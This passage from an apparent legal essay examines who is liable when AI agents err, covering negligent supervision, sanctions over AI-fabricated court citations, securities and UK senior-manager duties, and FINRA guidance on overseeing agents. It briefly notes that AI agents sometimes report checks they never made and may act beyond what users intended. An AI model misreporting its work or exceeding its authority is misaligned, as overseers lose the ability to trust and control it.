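| The handler knowingly made a false report about the policyholder out of personal spite | Probably | Doubtful, because of the personal motive |

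The first row reads "possibly" because liability depends on whether the handler owed the policyholder a duty of care. The policyholder's loss is purely financial, and negligence law sometimes restricts claims for such losses, as Herbosch notes. A claim under the insurance contract avoids that problem.

The claims manager is not vicariously liable in any of these cases. The manager set the target of 40 files a day and could have told the handler to stop, but the insurer is the employer. For the same reason, the head of claims and the members of the board are not vicariously liable either. Any of them might be liable for their own failures, such as negligent supervision, but only if they owed a duty themselves and are proved to have broken it.

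The third row shows how the present rule could reward a company for removing people from a chain. When a handler approves each letter, a careless approval may make the insurer vicariously liable. If the insurer lets the orchestrating agent send letters by itself, there is no human approval that could make it liable in this way. The policyholder can still rely on a contract, but a cyclist hit by another company's delivery robot would have to show that someone was careless in building, choosing or overseeing the robot, or find a law that imposes liability without fault.

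## The direct supervisor's duty to check

If no employee committed a tort in doing the work, a claimant can still argue that somebody was careless in choosing, instructing or overseeing the person or AI agent that did it. The first person to consider is the direct supervisor, who gives the AI agent its task or receives its result. In the insurance chain, that is the claims handler.

### Three kinds of carelessness

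Lawyers distinguish three ways of breaking the duty to supervise:

- Negligent selection means choosing someone without making reasonable inquiries. The insurer might be at fault if it bought company A's agent without trying it on old claims whose correct outcomes it knew.
- Negligent instruction means failing to give the training or directions that the work needs. "Clear these files" is a poor instruction if the insurer wants an assessor to look at doubtful claims first.
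- Negligent supervision means failing to watch the work or to act on problems. A handler who sends the agent's letters unread is an example.

All three require fault on the supervisor's side, unlike vicarious liability, and the worker can be an independent contractor as well as an employee.

As in any negligence claim, the claimant also has to prove that the carelessness caused the harm, which can be difficult. If a reasonable handler would have opened one file in ten and this handler opened none, the handler was careless. But a one-in-ten check would probably have missed the file about the ruined kitchen floor, so the policyholder may be unable to show that the carelessness made any difference.

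Some US courts also require the worker to have committed a tort, which an AI agent cannot do. A claimant could instead sue for ordinary negligence in using the agent, which raises much the same questions about how the defendant chose, instructed and checked it.

Lawyers are a useful case because their professional rules assign duties according to each person's position, and judges often publish their reasons when a lawyer files false material. But these decisions enforce duties to the court rather than compensate victims, and a judge can penalise a lawyer without proof that anyone lost money. They are therefore better evidence of what judges expect from a person who checks AI work than of what a policyholder could recover.

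### The rules for lawyers

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which US states adopt with their own changes. Three of the rules deal with supervision.

Rule 5.1 covers lawyers who manage a firm or supervise other lawyers. Managers must make reasonable efforts to put measures in place so that everyone follows the rules, and a direct supervisor must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the lawyer they supervise does too. Responsibility for someone else's breach is much narrower than vicarious liability. It applies only if a lawyer ordered the breach, knowingly approved it, or, as a manager or supervisor, learned of it in time to limit the damage and did not act.

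Under Rule 5.2, junior lawyers remain bound by the rules even when they follow orders. They have a defence if they followed a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty. That defence is unlikely to cover citing an invented case, because whether a case exists is not an arguable question.

Rule 5.3 imposes similar duties on lawyers who use help from non-lawyers, inside or outside the firm. In 2012 the ABA changed the rule's title from non-lawyer "assistants" to "assistance", and the rule's comments discuss outside services such as document management.

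The ABA applied these rules to AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). Managers must set clear policies on using generative AI, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and other staff meet their professional obligations when they use it. These efforts include training in what the tools can and cannot do. The opinion leaves the duties with people and does not treat the AI tool as a member of staff.

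How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not need to read every contract in the full set. The duty is stricter for court documents, where lawyers must review AI output, including citations, before filing it. State bars have since added their own guidance. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* mentions Washington State Bar Association opinion 202505, on competent use of AI and honesty towards courts.

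### An unchecked outline passes between two firms

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a federal case in California, the law firms Ellis George and K&L Gates represented a homeowner in a dispute with her insurer. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to produce an outline for a brief and sent it to lawyers at K&L Gates without telling them about the tools. They worked the outline into a ten-page brief, and nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing.

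Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle part of the case, found that about nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way and that at least two of the cases did not exist. When he asked about two citations he could not confirm, the lawyers sent a new version the same day. It left out those two but still contained about half a dozen errors from the AI outline. The covering email did not mention AI, and Wilner learned of its use only after he ordered a fuller explanation.

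According to the lawyers' sworn statements, a K&L Gates partner had worked with the outline's author for years and did not doubt his citations. The partner assumed, without asking, that someone would check them before filing. K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using AI legal research tools until they had been trained, and neither of its lawyers on the brief had access. This restriction could not have prevented the error, because the AI text came from another firm.

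In May 2025, Wilner ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 between them, with $26,100 covering his own fees for dealing with the problem and $5,000 going towards the other side's legal costs. He also disregarded the briefs and refused the document request they supported, which hurt the client although she had done nothing wrong. He did not penalise any individual lawyer, calling the episode "a collective debacle" and accepting the lawyers' apologies.

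Making the firms pay jointly is a sensible way to cover the cost of a shared failure, but it does little to show the next lawyer who receives an outline from a trusted colleague what he or she personally has to do.

### Sorting people by role

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco of the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama examined each lawyer's part in a similar failure. The law firm Butler Snow was defending a former head of the state's prisons, and two of its motions contained five false citations. One lawyer had drafted both motions and sent them to the two partners who supervised him. One partner added citations from ChatGPT. The drafter checked the additions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed the motions.

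| Lawyer or firm | Part in the motions | Did the judge impose a sanction? |
|---|---|---|
| Partner who added the citations | Used ChatGPT against firm policy and checked none of the results | Yes |
| Lawyer who drafted, signed and filed | Did not check the partner's citations | Yes |
| Partner who led the group | Let the drafter put his name on both motions, and only skimmed one | Yes |
| Associate named on one motion | Received drafts by email but did no work on them | No |
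| Lawyer named on the other motion by mistake | None | No |
| Butler Snow | Had warned its lawyers about AI since 2023 and required permission and full checks | No |

A senior lawyer passed the error to a more junior one. The drafter did not normally check citations the partners added, and the group leader did not expect him to. Neither this practice nor the partner's seniority excused him, which is the result Rule 5.2 would suggest.

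The group leader replied to the second draft within about fifteen minutes. He said he would have reviewed it more closely if he had been the only reviewer, which sounds a lot like social loafing. Manasco publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the bodies that license them. She thought fines were too weak, since courts had already imposed many without stopping the problem.

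Butler Snow avoided sanctions partly because of a gap in the rules. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to make a reasonable inquiry before presenting a document to a court, and normally makes the firm jointly responsible for a breach. But it does not apply to motions about the exchange of evidence before trial, like the ones in this case. Manasco therefore had to rely on the court's inherent power, which requires bad faith or something equivalent. She found that the three lawyers' conduct met this standard but the firm's did not. A good AI policy might protect a firm less where Rule 11 applies, or in a claim for ordinary negligence.

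England's High Court drew similar distinctions between people in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). A barrister still in training had cited five non-existent cases for a client of Haringey Law Centre, a charity. She denied using AI. In the court's view, either she had used it and her denial was untrue, or she had deliberately included fake cases.

The council's solicitor told the law centre in writing that he could not find the cases, then wrote again to say they did not exist. The barrister drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". The law centre's solicitor approved it after asking only for "I" and "me" to be changed to "we".

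The High Court cleared the paralegal who had sent that reply. She had referred every question to the solicitor or the barrister and followed the solicitor's instructions. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator over his response to the council's letters, which were a clear warning sign, and over how he had satisfied himself that the barrister was competent for the work. His selection of the barrister was at issue even though she was not his employee. The court also asked the barrister's regulator to consider whether those responsible for her training had supervised her properly. She said they had not, but her chambers disputed this.

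The paralegal and the Butler Snow drafter had both done what their seniors expected. But the drafter was a qualified lawyer who signed the documents himself, while the paralegal was working under a solicitor's supervision and had passed the problem up the chain.

### What the person who signs must check

The Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration cases, gave a more exact answer in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), where "UK" stands for an anonymous appellant. It dealt with two lawyers who had filed false citations. The Law Gazette reported that the tribunal reached its decision in November 2025 and published it later.

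One of the lawyers was a solicitor whose brother had drafted twenty pages of legal argument with four faulty citations. The solicitor, who first described his brother as a trainee and later as a very junior caseworker, had not checked the document before it was filed. The judges said it made no difference whether a trainee or ChatGPT had inserted the errors, because the qualified lawyer in charge had to ensure that someone checked and corrected the document. They referred the solicitor to his regulator.

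Lawyers who apply to the tribunal for judicial review must now confirm three things about each case they cite:

- The case exists.
- The citation given leads to it.
- It supports the point for which they cite it.

A database search can settle the first two. The third requires someone to read the relevant part of the case, and only that would catch a real case cited for something it did not decide. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, for example, one citation gave the name of a real criminal appeal about sentencing to support an argument about the exchange of evidence.

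Manasco quoted a 1989 US Supreme Court decision that described the signer's responsibility under Rule 11 as "personal, nondelegable". But she also criticised the group leader for not even asking someone else to check. So the signer can probably delegate the checking, but must make sure that it happens. This resembles the non-delegable duty of a school or hospital, except that the signer must be at fault to breach it. Manasco accepted that small citation errors sometimes occur despite a lawyer's best efforts.

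Lawyers cannot avoid the duty by letting others sign for them. Manasco cited *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, in which another court sanctioned lawyers who had let a colleague use their signatures on motions they had never seen. She released the Butler Snow associate partly because nothing showed that he had agreed to such an arrangement. By analogy, a claims handler who lets the orchestrating agent send letters in the handler's name should expect to answer for their contents.

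The Upper Tribunal went further and said that a supervisor who misses a junior's false citations is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check their own, because the supervisor has also failed to help the junior develop. That reasoning makes sense for a trainee but not for an AI agent, so it does not follow that overlooking an agent's mistake is worse than making the same mistake oneself.

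### When the person checking does not know about the AI

Neither the drafter nor the group leader in *Johnson v. Dunn* knew that their colleague had used ChatGPT. Manasco sanctioned them anyway, because they had made no effort to check the citations, wherever they came from. The High Court likewise considered that a lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research has the same duty to check it as a lawyer who relies on a trainee's work or an internet search.

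In the second case in that judgment, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, a client claiming £89.4 million had done legal research with AI and other online tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One invented decision carried the name of the judge dealing with the case. The client took the blame and tried to clear his solicitor, but the High Court found it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on a client for legal research.

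The solicitor's ignorance affected the penalty. Contempt of court, which can lead to prison, requires a person to know the material is false or to lack an honest belief that it is true. The court accepted that the solicitor had not realised the cases were fake, so it did not start contempt proceedings. It still referred him to his regulator. It did not refer a barrister who had seen the documents and advised against the application, because he had not put them before the court.

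A client may also have helped produce the false material in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery. As NWSidebar recounts, the claimants' lawyers filed three briefs over five months with 15 fake citations and eight invented quotations. In December 2025, the court fined the lead lawyer $15,500 and ordered payment of some of the other side's legal fees. It also permanently dismissed the claims because the evidence suggested that the client had taken part. The lead lawyer had shown no remorse, whereas another Oregon firm promptly admitted to two AI-generated citations, took steps to correct the problem, and satisfied the court without being sanctioned.

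Even the person who used AI may not realise they did. The other lawyer before the Upper Tribunal first insisted that nobody had used an AI language model to draft his document. He later concluded that he had probably clicked the AI mode in a Google search. When the judges tried Google's AI, it gave different panels of judges for the same non-existent case, depending on how they worded the question.

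This makes "Did you use AI?" a rather weak question at a handoff. Wilner was right to criticise the Ellis George lawyer for exposing colleagues to a risk they did not know about, and senders should disclose AI use when they know of it. But an "AI-assisted" label does not show whether anyone has checked the work, and readers may wrongly treat unlabelled work as safe. A more useful disclosure would list what has been checked, against which source, and what has not. In *Lacey*, it would probably have been enough for the sender to write that nobody had looked up the citations.

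Senders should also make their changes easy to see. The Butler Snow partner's additions appeared as marked changes in the first motion and as plain text in the second. The drafter checked neither set, so marking changes helps only if recipients know they have to check them.

The handler still has a duty to check the orchestrating agent's work when the agent discloses how it did that work. If the agent wrote in its letter that it had relied on one report and ignored the other documents, the handler would know where to look and have less excuse for not looking. Even if the agent wrote that it had verified everything, the handler would need some evidence, because AI agents sometimes report checks they have not made.

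### Whether checking cancels the benefit of delegating

Delegating the search for legal citations can save time even if the supervisor checks every citation, because finding a suitable case usually takes much longer than confirming one. At ten minutes each, checking all 27 citations in *Lacey* would have taken four and a half hours. Wilner's fees for dealing with the errors came to $26,100.

The objection is stronger when checking means doing most of the work again. Suppose the handler needs ten minutes to read a claim file properly. Reading 40 files would take six hours and forty minutes, nearly a full working day, so using the orchestrating agent would save very little time.

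But a duty to take reasonable care does not require the same check on every file. If eight of the 40 letters refuse a claim, reading only those files would take an hour and twenty minutes. Refusals deserve more attention because the policyholder bears the loss when the agent wrongly refuses a claim, while a wrong payment loses the insurer's own money, which it is free to risk. For the other 32 files, the insurer could test the agent in advance and check a sample, much as Opinion 512 allows for contract summaries.

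AI has improved greatly since the lawyers in these cases used it, and as errors become rarer, a lighter check may count as reasonable care. A lawyer who signs the Upper Tribunal's form still confirms every citation, however reliable the tool. That seems right for statements to a court, since checking takes little time and the judge relies on the lawyer's confirmation, but it would be a poor model for all delegated work.

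Requiring everyone in a chain to check everything would also be a mistake. Three lawyers at Butler Snow had some responsibility for the citations, and none of them looked one up. It would be better to name one person for each kind of result who must check it and confirm that the check is done. The others would still have to choose and instruct people carefully and act on warning signs. Naming a checker would not automatically protect them, but a group leader who had asked for a check and received confirmation would have had a far better answer for Manasco.

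These cases don't settle how good a check has to be. A fake citation is about the easiest error to find, and the lawyers who were penalised had checked little or nothing. None of them had checked carefully and still missed a subtle error, which often happens when people review an AI agent's work. In a negligence claim, the court would ask what a reasonable person in the handler's position would have found.

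The answer may depend partly on how much time the handler had. The High Court acknowledged that Haringey Law Centre was an overstretched charity but still referred the solicitor, and said that limited resources arguably made professional standards more important. A handler with 40 files a day may therefore get little sympathy for sending a refusal unread. But someone else set that target, and may have made a proper check impossible by doing so.

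## What more senior people owe

The claims manager who set the target of 40 files a day never read the letter about the ruined kitchen floor. The head of claims sees only monthly totals, and the board sees a summary of those. A duty to check the orchestrating agent's letters would make little sense for people who never receive them, but their decisions affected whether others had the time and information to do so.

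Four areas of law deal with people in this position. US securities law penalises managers at brokerage firms who fail to supervise their staff, and UK financial regulation holds named executives responsible for parts of a firm's business. US company law lets shareholders sue directors and officers who neglect oversight. US criminal law allows courts to convict an executive when their company breaks the rules on food or medicines. Only the UK rules would apply directly to a British insurer, but the others show how differently the law can treat a senior person who was not present.

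| Law | Test | Defence | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law, section 15(b)(4)(E) | Someone under the manager's supervision broke securities law, and the manager failed to supervise them reasonably | The firm had a reasonable system, and the manager followed it and saw no warning signs | The regulator proves the failure, and the manager proves the defence |
| UK duty of responsibility | The firm broke a rule in the executive's area, and the executive did not take reasonable steps to prevent it | No separate defence, because an executive who took reasonable steps is not in breach | The regulator proves everything |
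| US company law, *Caremark* | Directors or officers neglected oversight in bad faith | No separate defence, because a good-faith effort is enough | Shareholders prove bad faith, and must allege specific facts at the start |
| US criminal law, *Park* | The company broke food or drug law, and the executive had the power to prevent or correct it | The executive was powerless to do so | The executive produces some evidence of powerlessness, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt |

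### A reasonable system and no warning signs

Section 15(b)(4)(E) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, penalise a brokerage firm for failing to supervise someone who breaks securities law. A related provision lets the SEC penalise individual managers for the same failure.

For the defence to apply, the firm must have had procedures, and a system for applying them, that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation as far as practicable. The manager must also have carried out his or her own duties under that system and had no reasonable cause to believe that others were not following it. A manager who never saw the violation can therefore use the defence, but only if the system was sound and there were no warning signs, which securities lawyers call "red flags".

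The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that regulates brokerage firms under the SEC's oversight. Its own supervision rule, Rule 3110, requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business, according to FINRA's *GenAI*. FINRA has to prove that a system was inadequate, but not that anyone broke another rule as a result.

### The false bids at Salomon Brothers

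The SEC's *In the Matter of John H. Gutfreund* (1992) describes what happened when several executives learned of the same wrongdoing. Paul Mozer ran the US government bond trading desk at Salomon Brothers. The Treasury barred anyone from bidding for more than 35% of an auction at a single yield. In February 1991, Mozer bid for 35% of a $9 billion auction in Salomon's name, then submitted two more bids of the same size in the names of customers who knew nothing about them. Salomon received nearly 57% of the notes.

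The scheme began to come out by chance. One of the customers, Mercury Asset Management, belonged to the same group as another bidder, and the Treasury wrote to Mercury about how it would treat the two in future. Mozer, who received a copy, told Mercury that a clerk had made a mistake and asked it to keep the matter quiet. On 24 April he showed the letter to his boss, John Meriwether, and admitted to one false bid, but said he had never done anything like it before or since.

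Meriwether warned Mozer that this could end his career, and told the firm's president, Thomas Strauss. The next morning the two of them met Donald Feuerstein, the chief legal officer, and a few days later all three met John Gutfreund, the chairman and chief executive. Feuerstein said the bid was a criminal act and that they should report it to the government, although they probably had no legal duty to. All four came away believing that Strauss or Gutfreund would make the report. They did not discuss investigating Mozer or limiting what he could do, because each man left that to someone else:

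- Meriwether believed he had no further responsibility once he had told his superiors, unless they instructed him to act.
- Strauss expected Meriwether, as Mozer's boss, and Feuerstein, who was in charge of legal and compliance matters, to do whatever was necessary.
- Feuerstein expected the government to tell Salomon how to investigate once it had the report.
- Gutfreund expected the others to handle it.

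Meanwhile, Mozer carried on. On 25 April, the day of the first meeting, Salomon submitted a bid $1 billion larger than the customer had authorised, and in May it submitted another that was $500 million too large. Feuerstein repeatedly urged Gutfreund and Strauss to report the false February bid, but in June Gutfreund met Treasury officials about the May auction without mentioning it. Salomon told the government only on 9 August, after outside lawyers had found more false bids. The SEC later alleged ten false bids, the earliest in August 1989.

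The SEC concluded that Gutfreund, Strauss and Meriwether all failed to supervise Mozer. Supervisors must respond vigorously even to a warning sign, and these three knew that Mozer had admitted to a false bid. They should have made sure someone questioned his colleagues and reviewed the papers from the February auction, which would have revealed a second false bid. They could also have kept him away from customer bids in the meantime. In June, after press reports about the May auction, Strauss and Gutfreund told him to bid less aggressively, so they evidently had the power to restrain him.

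Meriwether was right to report the problem to his superiors, but he remained Mozer's supervisor. Strauss should have followed up, even if he thought others were dealing with it. The SEC added that supervisors who know of wrongdoing cannot escape liability by failing to assign anyone to deal with it. The statutory defence was unavailable because Salomon had no adequate system for preventing or detecting such violations.

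Feuerstein was not Mozer's direct supervisor, and the SEC did not penalise him. But it warned that legal or compliance officers become supervisors if they have enough "responsibility, ability or authority to affect the conduct" of the employee. Once involved in the response to misconduct, such officers must act or know that others are acting. If management does nothing, they should consider going to the board or regulators, or resigning. Mary Schapiro, then an SEC commissioner, acknowledged in 1993 that the lack of a clear line might cause uncertainty, but argued that compliance officers had no reason to panic. By analogy, an insurer's head of technology who can switch off the orchestrating agent might share responsibility for it after learning that it refuses valid claims.

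Gutfreund paid $100,000 and agreed never again to be chairman or chief executive of a securities firm. Strauss paid $75,000 and accepted a six-month suspension, and Meriwether paid $50,000 and accepted a three-month suspension. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the censure of Gutfreund would be unusually harsh, because not even the top officials of Drexel Burnham Lambert, a bank brought down by insider trading, had faced penalties for failing to supervise.

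The executives settled without admitting the findings, so no court tested them. The executives had also been told about the violation, whereas the head of claims knows nothing about the plumber's invoice. The two cases would be more alike if the handler found several wrong refusals and told the claims manager, the manager told the head of claims, and each of them assumed that company A would repair its agent.

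### FINRA's guidance on AI agents

Section 15(b)(4)(E) applies only if "another person" commits a violation, so an AI agent's mistake alone is probably not enough to trigger it. The SEC would have to find a person or company that broke the law in using the agent.

The SEC has penalised a failure to supervise in a case about investment models rather than AI agents. In January 2025, two companies in the Two Sigma group agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. The SEC found that staff knew by 2019 about weaknesses in the firm's computer models but that the firm did not deal with them adequately until 2023, which it treated as a breach of the firm's own duties to its clients. It separately found that the firm had failed to supervise an employee who made unauthorised changes to the models.

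Rule 3110 is better suited to AI agents because it concerns the firm's supervisory system. FINRA first discussed the risks of agents in its annual report of 9 December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The risks included agents acting beyond what the user intended and reasoning in so many steps that no one can trace the result. FINRA suggested that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, record its actions, restrict its behaviour and decide where a human should step in.

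In January 2026, Greg Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, wrote in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that ordinary supervision may not be enough for AI agents. Ruppert wrote that agents lack the unwritten knowledge that employees have and may not have the transparency or predictability that traditional supervision relies on. The post created no new requirements.

FINRA's next annual report, published on 7 December 2026, is more specific. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), it suggests giving agents narrow access to systems, and none to those for trading, making payments or changing accounts. It also suggests detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. A quarter of FINRA's member firms have reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

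The law firm Snell & Wilmer, in *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI*, reads the earlier report as bringing any AI system that can take action into the core of Rule 3110. FINRA's own wording is milder, telling firms what they "may wish to consider". Still, a firm that ignored all these suggestions might struggle to show that its supervisory system was reasonable.

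Logs and alerts help only if someone reads them. On the morning of 1 August 2012, automated systems at the trading firm Knight Capital sent staff 97 emails that referred to an error in the firm's order-routing software. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the market opened, the software made trades that cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Knight paid a $12 million penalty for inadequate controls.

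### Delegating to an "appropriate person"

Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, regulators approve people for a firm's most senior roles, and a written statement sets out in advance what each of them is responsible for. The law calls only these people "senior managers", so "approved executives" is clearer here. The head of claims might be one, but the claims manager probably would not be.

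The UK government (2015) described senior managers' duty of responsibility as a statutory requirement to take reasonable steps to prevent regulatory breaches in the areas they manage. Parliament had passed a version for banks that required senior managers to prove they had taken such steps, but it moved the burden of proof to the regulator before that version took effect. This change could matter a great deal with AI agents, because if nobody can reconstruct why an agent refused a claim, the regulator may struggle to prove what the head of claims should have done differently. But the lack of records could itself be evidence that the head of claims had not taken reasonable steps.

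A separate conduct rule requires approved executives to take reasonable steps to ensure that they delegate their responsibilities only to an "appropriate person", and that they oversee the delegate effectively. Finn, Stringer and Nakvi point out in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that the regime has never required executives to do everything themselves. However, the rule does not define "appropriate person" for work delegated to software.

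One could treat the AI agent as the delegate and assess its competence. This reading at least encourages the insurer to test the agent, but it fits the rule badly. Guidance from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) refers to delegating to individuals, whether employees or outside contractors, and to their competence, knowledge and seniority. An AI agent has no seniority, and the FCA cannot discipline it.

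The better reading is that the head of claims delegates to the claims manager, who then uses the agent as a tool. Whether the manager is an appropriate person to delegate to then depends on whether he or she understands the agent well enough to oversee it and has enough time and authority to do so. A manager who cannot lower the daily target or switch off the agent may not qualify, however experienced. The agent still needs oversight under this reading, because approved executives must also take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under effective control.

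Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, examined how well the regime suits AI in *The Mills Review*, which the FCA published in July 2026. The review concludes that the regime works well while a human makes the decision, even if AI recommends it. Oversight is harder when AI prepares a decision for a human to authorise, as the orchestrating agent does for the handler. The regime reaches a "pressure point" when AI acts within set boundaries and a human only monitors it. Executives are still accountable then, but it is harder for them to exercise control or prove that they did.

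The Mills Review recommends that the FCA clarify what counts as reasonable steps under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. A&O Shearman writes in *Report issued by the Mills Review* that the regime itself will not change, and the firm expected examples of good and poor practice later in 2026. The UK government also wants to halve the regime's regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability robust, according to its *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*. A lighter regime could mean fewer forms without weakening the duty, but it makes clear guidance on reasonable steps more important.

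David Geale of the FCA told a parliamentary committee that individuals are "on the hook" for harm from AI, according to FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*. The same article notes that no enforcement case has yet set a precedent for overseeing AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard argues that older cases about new IT systems offer some guidance.

One such case concerned Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB. In 2018, TSB moved its customers' records to a new system, and many customers could not use their accounts. A sister company had done much of the work, using many subcontractors. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which runs the regime with the FCA, fined Abarca £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised this outsourcing properly, including checking whether the sister company was ready. A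 head of claims who accepts company A's assurance that its agent is accurate, without asking for evidence from the insurer's own claims, would make a similar mistake.

### Boards and officers

Directors owe their oversight duty to the company, so it is usually shareholders who sue on the company's behalf. The policyholder cannot rely on that duty.

Many large US companies are registered in Delaware, where *Caremark* (1996) is the leading case on what directors owe when they do not know about misconduct at their company. A healthcare company had paid about $250 million over allegations that it had illegally paid doctors for referring patients. The judge, William Allen, concluded that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings problems to their attention.

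The Delaware Supreme Court later confirmed that directors can breach this duty by failing to set up any reporting system, or by setting one up and consciously ignoring it. Either breach requires bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job, so even gross carelessness is not enough. Allen thought a claim for breach of this duty might be the hardest kind in company law to win.

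A duty to act on warning signs could encourage directors to avoid hearing about them. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) limits that risk. Three people died after eating Blue Bell Creameries ice cream contaminated with listeria. According to the shareholders, managers had received warnings for years, but the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and did not require managers to report problems. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed. It held that the company's compliance with food regulations did not show that the board itself was monitoring safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

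Paying valid claims is arguably as central to an insurer as safe food is to Blue Bell. A board that lets an AI agent refuse claims and receives reports only on the size of the backlog might be vulnerable to this kind of lawsuit in Delaware. But the standard in *Marchand* is low. Even a rather superficial quarterly report on wrong refusals would probably defeat an allegation that the directors had made no effort.

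In *McDonald's* (2023), a Delaware judge held that officers, the executives who run a company day to day, owe a similar duty. Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. The duty normally covers only an officer's own area, though an officer may have to report a sufficiently serious warning sign elsewhere. Shareholders must still prove bad faith. The judge dismissed the case weeks later, after finding that the directors had responded to the problem and that the shareholders could not bypass the board to sue Fairhurst.

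The head of claims, if an officer, could therefore be liable to the company for knowingly ignoring wrong refusals. Such a case would be very hard to win over a silent error, because the head of claims cannot knowingly ignore something that nobody has reported.

In *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, Petrin (2026) sees similar difficulties wherever liability depends on what someone knew or intended. Petrin argues that AI does not yet transform directors' and officers' duties, although courts have given almost no specific guidance on how those duties apply to it. Lawsuits by outsiders could help provide that guidance. If courts hold companies liable for using untested AI agents, for example, boards will find it harder to argue that testing is a technical detail they can leave to others.

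Petrin thinks AI may eventually move the law towards holding the company accountable, with managers' personal fault playing only a marginal role. That would make it easier to compensate victims when no individual was clearly at fault. But *The Mills Review* gives a good reason to keep personal duties: a company may treat fines as a cost of growth. Gutfreund could not pass the loss of his career on to Salomon's shareholders, as the company could with a fine.

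### Convicting an executive who delegated

*United States v. Park* (1975) went furthest in holding a senior person to account. John Park was chief executive of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970, the Food and Drug Administration told him about rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse. Its inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse in late 1971, and the agency wrote to him again. Park consulted Acme's head of legal affairs, who said that the vice-president in charge of Baltimore was taking corrective action. When inspectors returned in March 1972, conditions had improved but there were still signs of rodents.

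Park argued that he had delegated sanitation to dependable people and could not have done anything more constructive. A jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions six to three. The prosecution did not have to prove that Park intended the offence or knew about it, only that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so.

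The majority answered the objection that this punishes people for their position. It said that the offence depends on power to prevent the harm, not on a job title, and that an executive who was powerless to prevent it has a defence. In his dissent, Justice Potter Stewart accepted that an executive could be guilty through carelessness, but complained that the trial judge's instructions had let the jury convict Park without finding that he had been careless.

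That reply is convincing in *Park*, because the problems in Philadelphia had already warned him that his system of delegation was not working. It is weaker where the executive had no warning, since a chief executive has at least some power over almost everything a company does. The penalty can also be much heavier than a $250 fine. In 2016, a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg-company executives who had pleaded guilty under the same law after a salmonella outbreak, although they said they had not known the eggs were contaminated.

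The rule would transfer easily to AI agents, because the prosecution has to prove that the food was kept in insanitary conditions, not that a worker was careless. If Acme had used an AI agent to schedule pest control, Park's position would have been much the same. But US courts apply the rule mainly to laws protecting public health and safety, and it would not cover a wrongly refused insurance claim.

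### From checking work to maintaining a system

In all four areas, a senior person is mostly responsible for the system through which others do and check the work. A lawyer who signs a court document must make sure that someone has looked up the citations. Strauss had to make sure that Salomon had a working way to catch false bids, and to act when he learned of one, but he did not have to inspect every bid. The rules differ mainly in how badly a system must fail before anyone is personally liable. The SEC and the UK regulators need to show only unreasonable supervision, while shareholders under Delaware law must prove bad faith.

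The claims manager's duty to maintain the system includes giving the handler enough time to read the refusals. If the handler says that 40 files a day leaves no time for this, that is a warning sign, and the manager must still act on it after telling the head of claims. The head of claims has to decide who will investigate and who can stop the agent in the meantime. The board needs a report that covers wrong refusals as well as the backlog.

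Silent errors make this harder because they produce no warning signs on their own. Salomon's executives learned about Mozer only because the Treasury happened to write to a customer. An insurer can avoid relying on such luck by having an assessor reopen a sample of refused claims and by tracking how many refusals it reverses after complaints. If the head of claims sees only the number of closed files, a month with a hundred wrong refusals will look like a good one.

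## Who answers when the agents come from several companies

The insurer's managers can build a system around the AI agent they bought, but they have much less control over the agents it calls. Company A's orchestrating agent picked company B's document-reading agent while it was running, perhaps from a directory with dozens of alternatives. Nobody at the insurer, company A or company B approved the combination, and the insurer may not have known company B existed.

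Anita Srinivasan, writing on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* blog in June 2026, argues that AI liability law is mostly designed for a simpler arrangement, in which one company builds a system, another deploys it, and a user directs it. A victim can then find out who built the system, and some human authorised it to act. Neither is certain when an agent calls other companies' agents on its own.

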